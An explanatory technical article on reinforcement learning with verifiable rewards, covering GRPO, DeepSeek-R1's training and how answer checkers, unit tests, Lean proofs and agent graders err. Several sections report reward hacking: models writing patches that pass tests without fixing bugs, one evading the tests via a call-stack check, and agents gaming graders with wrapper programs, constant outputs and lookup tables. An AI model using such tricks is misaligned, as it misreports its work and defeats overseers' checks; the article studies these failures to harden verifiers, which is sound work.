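# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for language models: what makes the training signal clean, objective and stable enough to scale

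## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and how does it train a model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training a language model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks every attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the right ones become more likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution or grade the attempts by hand. Mathematics and code were the first uses, and Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, a 2026 online reference book, adds formal proofs, the use of software tools and environments in which a model acts as an agent.

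### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

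Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response the developer wants the model to imitate. This teaches the model to answer a question and stop, but it also makes the model depend on what the example responses contain. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking a model would need to see to reason well.

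Reinforcement learning trains a model without example responses. The model generates its own responses, some procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to raise the expected reward. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call each complete response sampled during training a rollout. Reinforcement learning used to be a light final stage of training, but it now takes more computing power than pre-training on balance, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on current practice by Lambert (2026).

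### A checked result in place of a predicted preference

Most chatbot users first met reinforcement learning in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its responses and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

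$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. What comes out is a prediction of human preference, and the policy then trains to score well on that prediction.

RLVR keeps this scheme and swaps out the reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the work that gave the method its name, put a verification function in its place:

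$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the response is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, then trains to maximise the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

over its own responses. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Tülu 3 used $\alpha = 10$. DeepSeek-R1 used 1 for a correct mathematical answer.

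Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* compares two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Scoring the response means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, which have no answer key. The other asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A few lines of code can extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. For a programming task, unit tests check the response by running the model's program on inputs with known correct outputs. The team that named the method originally planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but dropped the idea because a test can accept many different correct programs when there is no single true answer.

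Replacing a reward model with a verifiable reward is appealing because reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained against one for long enough will find responses that it wrongly scores highly. Earning reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining the reward model during training would have required more computing power and complicated the process. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward while training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The verified reward alone gave better and less noisy results than the combination. This was one experiment on one easy dataset, so it is only weak evidence about mixed rewards in general.

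An answer-matcher checks only the final answer, so a model gets full reward even when it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Some tasks can't be checked this way at all. For example, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically.

### One training step, worked through

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for the question about prime numbers. Two reach the correct answer, 77. The other six get it wrong. For example, one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another forgets 2 and gets 75. The checker gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, no matter how close their answers are.

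How do eight numbers change a network with billions of parameters? The aim is to increase the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is each possible response's probability times its reward, added up. Nobody can list every response. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the slope of $J$ into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

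$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over sampled responses. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move them. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a string comparison or a compiler, neither of which is differentiable.

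Rewards of 1 and 0 make a noisy signal when used directly. The update makes the sampled correct rollouts more likely and does nothing directly about the failures. Subtracting a baseline, a typical reward for the prompt, reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this baseline. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of the updates.

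Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, takes the baseline from the group of rollouts itself. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. In the example the mean is $2/8 = 0.25$. The variance is $(2\times 0.75^2 + 6\times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The positive and negative amounts cancel exactly. A reward of 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale.

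The update then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. In the basic method every token of a rollout carries the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution gets the same push as the decisive step, and the two come apart only over many rollouts, as the decisive step turns up more often among the successes. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about $+2.65$, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight had been correct, or none, every reward would equal the mean and the question would have taught the model nothing.

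GRPO's predecessor was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. The prediction is also hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. When Guo and colleagues compared the algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default value of one setting and nearly as well once they had tuned it. GRPO's advantages are thus mainly that it uses less memory and needs less tuning, but it requires several rollouts for every prompt.

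### Fresh and stale samples

The policy gradient assumes that rollouts are on-policy, meaning that the current policy generated them. Rollouts from an older or otherwise different version of the policy are off-policy, and nearly every large run uses some. When training R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. By the sixteenth update, the policy had already changed fifteen times since the rollouts were sampled.

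GRPO corrects for this with importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution so that they can stand in for samples from another. The weight is a ratio $\rho$: the probability that the current policy gives to the sampled text, divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. The algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

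less a KL penalty like the one above. The clip function holds $\rho$ within a band around 1 whose width $\varepsilon$ the developer chooses. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the incentive to raise a probability disappears once it has grown by 20 per cent. Without such a limit, a few lucky samples could drag the policy a long way in a single batch.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on its own correct answers, sampled either from the starting model or from the current model as training progressed. The two methods performed about equally well early on, when the current model still resembled the starting one. Later, sampling from the current model gave clearly better results.

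### Two scores and a warning light

Researchers report the results of such training mostly as pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A policy that gets the prime-number question right a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 90 per cent on it.

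Two models can have the same pass@1 on a benchmark but very different pass@8. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, while a second model solves every problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but the first has a pass@8 of 50 per cent and the second has a pass@8 above 99 per cent. Training the second model to solve the problems more reliably can raise its pass@1 a great deal, but can barely raise its pass@8, which is already close to 100 per cent. Shao and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024. Reinforcement learning improved their model's accuracy when they took the majority answer among many samples, but did not change pass@k. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding to its basic abilities.

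A third quantity, entropy, helps detect trouble during a run. It measures how spread out the policy's choices are at each position, and equals $-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$, summed over every possible next token $v$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. Reinforcing successful answers tends to concentrate probability, which lowers entropy. When entropy is near zero, the rollouts in a group are almost identical and earn the same reward, so their advantages vanish.

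### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers trained language models on whether their answers were right before the name RLVR existed. Lambert traces the practice to STaR (2022) and TRICE (2023), which used known answers to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. The modern recipe developed over about a year, and neither of its two best-known forerunners included every part of it.

DeepSeekMath, published in February 2024, trained with GRPO and used a learned reward model instead of a checker to score 64 answers per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. Tülu 3, published that November, used a checker and trained with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts drawn from grade-school problems, competition problems and instructions with checkable constraints such as a required format. Its gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3 to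 87.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K. DeepSeekMath limited responses to 1,024 tokens and Tülu 3 to 2,048, which left little room for training to reinforce longer reasoning when it helped.

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 but did not publish the method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a full description of its method. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO with rule-based rewards directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. It gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the length limit was raised during the run from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

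On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer among 16 samples raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The model increasingly reviewed its own steps during training, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose abruptly. Its responses also grew longer throughout training, though the reward did not favour length.

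R1-Zero showed that a base model can learn to reason at length from right-or-wrong rewards alone. However, its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in its training data also included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which they had not included deliberately.

R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese within a single argument. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and Codeforces is a competitive programming site that gives contestants chess-style ratings.

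| Checkpoint | Training stage | AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1534 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1687 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on selected outputs and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1746 |
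| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based and preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2029 |

The readable solutions for Dev1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, and human annotators and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. The next stage added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. For Dev3, the team sampled many responses, kept the good ones and added general material such as writing tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports a total of about 800,000 examples. The last stage brought back reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

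Fine-tuning for readability lowered the AIME score by nearly 19 points, and the next round of reinforcement learning recovered 15 of them. After all four stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 71.5 per cent against 75.8. The longer recipe mostly improved instruction-following, readability and programming. Developers have since rearranged the stages. Lambert describes a 2026 pattern in which a laboratory trains separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trains one final model to reproduce what the specialists do.

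Guo and colleagues attribute their success to "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". The calculation behind each training step suggests slightly different requirements. The reward has to be accurate, since it alone decides which rollouts the update favours. The problems have to be learnable, meaning that the policy solves them on some attempts and fails on others. The updates have to be stable, because extra computing power helps only if the policy stays coherent and keeps producing varied answers over thousands of updates.

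## What makes a reward objective, and where do automatic checkers err?

An objective reward must use a criterion fixed in advance, give the same response the same verdict every time, and match what the task's designer meant to ask. Almost any program meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on how well the program's author anticipated the responses it would judge.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four verifiers, as researchers call the programs or models that check a response and return the reward. One of the four compares numbers with a relative tolerance. It accepts an answer $a$ to a problem with reference answer $g$ whenever

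$$|a-g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|.$$

If the reference is 500, the margin is 0.05 and 501 fails, but if the reference is 10,000, the margin is 1 and 10,001 passes. When Xin gave this verifier answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. A tolerance that scales with the reference suits rounded measurements but not counts. The verifier applies a written rule consistently, yet it rewards wrong answers, and a developer who tested it only on problems with small whole-number answers would miss this error.

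A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Papers on this topic also often use precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. A recall of 90 per cent therefore means a false-negative rate of 10 per cent.

### Matching answers in mathematics

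A verifier for mathematics usually works in three stages. It finds the final answer in the response, often inside a box specified in the prompt. It normalises the text by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting. Then it compares the result with the reference answer, first as a string, then as a number within some tolerance, and finally as an algebraic expression, using a symbolic mathematics library to rearrange it.

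An error at any stage can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a problem about the diagonals of a polygon with $n$ sides. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners, and the verifier rejected the model's equivalent answer, $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another problem, the model gave an angle as 45° and received no reward because the reference answer was $\pi/4$.

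To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth set on general science, and agreed with GPT-4o on almost all of them. The table shows the recall of three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

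| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was 98 per cent or higher throughout, so nearly all of these verifiers' errors are rejections of correct answers. VERL's verifier does worst on mathematics because it mainly compares strings. Recall also fell as the models being checked got stronger, since problems that only a strong model can solve tend to have answers that can be written in many ways. The labels only record whether an answer matches the reference, so they don't reveal when the reference itself is wrong.

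Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that another common verifier had rejected and found that 87,000 of them, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. An answer counted as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came next, and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

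The 38.5 per cent is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong answer and one correct answer in ten. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, the verifier rejects 60 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, so 13 per cent of the rejected answers are correct. If a better model gets 900 right, the verifier rejects 90 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the share rises to 47 per cent even though the verifier hasn't changed.

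Some of the failures are trivial. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. The four verifiers accepted 95.2, 87.3, 79.9 and 53.8 per cent of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. The last two figures are for the same library, Hugging Face's math-verify, under two settings that gave different results on about half of the rewrites. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93 per cent of the failures, most often a full stop or a line break at the end of the answer. Models don't produce these variants as often as Xin's program did, so the percentages aren't estimates of error rates in training. But they show that a paper's reported accuracy depends on settings that the paper may not mention.

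Unlike the others, the verifier that accepted 87.3 per cent failed only by crashing on some rewrites. It judged all the other rewrites correctly. If a training program turns a crash into a reward of 0, the model still loses credit for a correct answer.

### Using a language model to compare answers

A language model can match 45° with $\pi/4$ without a hand-written rule. Huang and colleagues compared rule-based verifiers with model-based ones and got the best results by applying the rules first and having the model check only the answers they rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics datasets, the Hugging Face rules alone had a recall of 87.7 per cent and a precision of 98.8 per cent. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained as a verifier raised recall to 97.6 per cent and lowered precision only to 98.0 per cent.

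Those figures come from genuine attempts at the problems. The team also wrote deliberately worthless answers of 13 kinds for 471 problems, including a lone bracket, gibberish, and a sentence claiming that the answer is correct. One general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 44 per cent of the answers that consisted of an empty symbol. The team then fine-tuned a verifier of its own. On the cases the rules had rejected, this raised precision from 68 to 73 per cent and recall from 49 to 62 per cent, but the verifier also accepted reassuring sentences 35 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent before fine-tuning. A policy trained with this verifier as its reward learned to write such worthless answers. Another family of verifiers, xVerify, gives its verdict without reasoning first, and it accepted the main kinds of worthless answer about 1 per cent of the time at most.

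A model-based verifier can be more accurate than a rule-based one and still be a riskier source of reward. A developer can measure on a fixed sample how often the rules reject correct answers, but the model's false positives depend on what the policy writes.

### Unit tests for code

Unit tests can accept many different correct programs, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to include, and they can enforce requirements that aren't in the task.

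SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, shows both problems. Each task comes with some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that should pass both before and after the fix. The model gets the report and the code but not the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

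OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reported on a second look at 138 of those 500. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and a further team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks:

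- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and required one particular implementation. A task from the code checker pylint asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a solution that works under any other name crashes before the tests run.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for extra functionality. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
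- The remaining 5.1 per cent had assorted other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a good model kept failing them, so the 59.4 per cent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Because of these flaws, and because models had evidently seen some of the solutions in training, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Reviewers again found overly strict tests, but for 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the fault they picked most often was tests that covered too little, which let incomplete fixes pass.

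Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for false positives of this kind. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a language model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran every passing patch alongside the fix the project's developers had adopted, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 22.4 per cent of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8 per cent. One patch checked the call stack, the record of running functions, and applied the required change except inside the two test functions that would have detected it.

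A patch can differ from the official fix and still be acceptable, because bug reports leave a good deal open. If only differences on inputs that the bug report describes count, Sonnet 5.5's rate falls to 21.8 per cent. These results come from a deliberate attack. Ordinary attempts better show what a training run would encounter, and Rajan examined 873 that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong. Other reviewing models put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, and no person labelled any of the cases. One of the wrong patches was supposed to load every syntax highlighter in a library but loaded only 400 of 589.

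Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, conclude that answer-matching rules mostly reject correct work while unit tests mostly accept wrong work. They cite an experiment that used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and cut measured pass rates by up to 28.9 per cent. OpenAI's audit seems to contradict them because it started from tasks that a model kept failing, which is where wrongly rejected solutions turn up. Rajan started from patches that passed, and so found wrongly accepted ones. One test suite can easily make both errors, by requiring a particular function name and never checking what the function does with an unusual input.

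### Proof checkers

Proof checkers come closest to a verifier that can't be wrong. In Lean, the system that most AI provers use, a proof is a piece of code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that it proves a given formal statement. A person, or increasingly a language model, has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful.

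Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems and found translation errors in both directions, some of which made the problems too easy. One problem about repeating sequences required that no smaller number be a period, but the translation counted zero as a smaller number. Every sequence repeats after a shift of zero, so the condition was impossible to meet, and any conclusion can be proved from an impossible assumption. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

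Other statements were impossible to prove. One problem in the ProverBench set concerns the integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$. With $u=y-2x$, the solutions satisfy $u+x\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$, but the published problem swaps $x$ and $u$. The solution $x=0$, $y=1$ gives $u=1$, which satisfies the correct formula with $n=0$. In the published version, some power of $2+\sqrt3$ would have to equal $\sqrt3$, and none does. A policy training on this problem would get a reward of 0 however well it reasoned.

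Lean's arithmetic causes subtler errors. Lean defines $2/0$ as 0 so that every operation has a value, and for natural numbers it also defines $2-3$ as 0. A translator who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks right but doesn't mean what they intended.

An automated search over 13 versions of the five sets, containing about 10,000 problems, raised 4,833 warnings. This isn't a count of errors, because many of the warnings are harmless and copies of the same problem were counted separately. In 398 cases, the search proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the unprovable statements by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one then solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

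The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one automated tactic report success on a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three claimed proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### The final state of an agent's environment

An agent takes many actions, such as editing files, running commands and querying databases, but its verifier usually checks only the final state. The verifier might run hidden tests on the edited code, or build the submitted program and feed it inputs. This makes sense when there are many legitimate ways to do a task, but it also lets an agent produce the right final state without doing the work.

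*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published record of what goes wrong. It describes training groups of agents in 147 environments and making 305 fixes to 114 of them during the work. In one environment, the task was to write a database server from scratch in the language Rust. An agent passed by submitting a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. In another, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75 per cent of the best honest score, because so many of the test files were meant to produce errors, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. The most widespread fault, found in 60 environments, was that feedback to the agent revealed part of the answer. In one case, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests by name.

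False negatives were also common. The team fixed incorrect grading or impossible tasks in 34 environments, caused by errors such as swapped arguments, mistaken units and wrong reference answers. In 23, safeguards against cheating had blocked honest work or the verifier had hidden its own results. Zarov and colleagues warn that false negatives tend to occur with particular kinds of behaviour, so training on them discourages that behaviour instead of just adding noise.

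These figures count faulty environments, not the rollouts that got the wrong reward. Gupta and Joshi measured how often tool-using agents exploited automatic graders, and found rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent of runs across 13 leading models. Tightening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing honest success.

### Testing and repairing a verifier before training

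The cheapest test is to run the verifier on responses whose correct verdict is already known. The reference solution should pass, and an empty answer or a constant one should score about zero. Where one outcome dominates the test cases, as with the WebAssembly interpreter, Zarov and colleagues changed the scoring formula. Instead of counting correct verdicts, they gave credit for

$$J = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{valid input}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{invalid input}),$$

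a quantity called Youden's J. A program that reports an error for everything accepts nothing, so both terms are 0 and so is its score. One that accepts everything gets $1-1=0$.

Developers can reduce false negatives by making the verifier accept more forms of a correct answer. They can store several versions of the reference answer, strip a final full stop before comparing, or pass rejected answers to a second verifier, as Huang and colleagues did. Each change may also let wrong answers through, so developers need to test it on wrong answers as well as right ones.

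Reducing false positives in code checking requires more tests, and the usual way to find out which ones is to collect wrong solutions that pass. Both collecting the solutions and writing the tests are hard to automate. When Rajan had a model look for exploits without seeing the official fix, 31 per cent of the passing patches it offered as exploits were the official fix. Short bugs often have one short solution, so a model trying to cheat may solve the problem by accident. Of the new tests that a language model wrote to block the exploits, 61.9 per cent failed on the official fix, so adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A second model judged whether the tests blocked the exploits, but 30 of the 61 favourable verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong. It declared seven hackable tasks repaired when only one was. Rajan therefore keeps a new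 test only if the official fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it when both are run. Under that rule, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's training data.

Even a working test may block only one version of a trick. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a C compiler and were given sample programs. To catch submissions that had stored the expected outputs, the verifier renamed the variables in each sample and changed the spacing. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, matched all 518 altered programs, and scored 1,247, when the best honest score was 289. Rewriting the programs more deeply, for example by adding redundant brackets, made the table miss 98.6 per cent of the time. The team considers freshly generated test programs the only complete fix.

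### Fuzzing

Fuzzing finds software bugs by feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. Applied to a verifier, it searches for wrong answers that pass. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed three small verifiers, which checked arithmetic answers, tool calls written in JSON, and short Python functions. Ray deliberately put typical bugs into each verifier and wrote a stricter version without them. A generator then altered responses in set ways, such as putting the right number early in a response that ended on a wrong one, changing the name of the tool being called, or writing a program that printed the expected result without computing it. Both versions of the verifier judged every response, whose correctness was already known. Each response that the buggy version accepted and the strict one rejected revealed a specific flaw.

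| Verifier | Wrong responses per run | Correct responses per run | False-positive rate, buggy | False-positive rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 80 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 0 | 55.7% | 0% |

The rates are averages over ten runs with different random samples. Ray also added the repairs one at a time. In arithmetic, requiring the response to mark its final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83 to 23 per cent, a check for contradictory answers did not lower it further, and a tighter numerical comparison brought it to zero. For Python functions, ignoring printed output cut the rate from 55 to 26 per cent, and hidden tests brought it to zero. A search that could see only the rewards found a flaw in the checker within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials.

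The rates in the buggy column describe bugs that Ray planted, so they don't measure how often working verifiers err. The zeros for the tool-call and Python runs are even harder to interpret, because those runs contained no correct responses and a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero. Similarly, when Ray tried an existing tool, jsonschema, on 80 wrong tool calls, it accepted none of them, but only because it failed to read any. In a separate trial of 20 Python programs, the strict verifier accepted all four correct ones, which is reassuring but very little evidence.

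The test also favored the strict versions, because the same person chose the bugs, the repairs and the kinds of wrong answer. Results on real software were harder to judge. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic responses, all of which mentioned the right number in passing without marking it as the final answer. Whether that counts as a bug depends on what the prompt asked for.

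A small test set can also miss rare errors. A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad response in a thousand has an 89 per cent chance of getting through 120 independent cases without an error ($0.999^{120}\approx 0.89$), and a 30 per cent chance of getting through 1,200. If half of the 8,192 rollouts that DeepSeek generated at a time for R1 had been wrong, that verifier would have rewarded about four of the wrong ones, and the policy would have become more likely to write others like them. Those responses also would not resemble the generator's templates, because they come from a model whose outputs change as it trains. For this reason, Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days throughout their run. Reviewers had read the code and missed many of the faults that the team later found in the agents' rollouts and fixed.

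## How much random error in the reward can training tolerate?

A checker that makes mistakes can still train a model, because each update adds up many verdicts and random mistakes partly cancel out. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of the signal survives and what happens when none does.

### One number for a checker's errors

The theory sums up a checker's errors with Youden's J, the formula that gave a score of zero to the program that printed "error" for every input:

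$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR},$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses to a problem are wrong. The average reward is

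$$q = \mathrm{TPR}\,(1-p) + \mathrm{FPR}\,p = \mathrm{TPR} - Jp,$$

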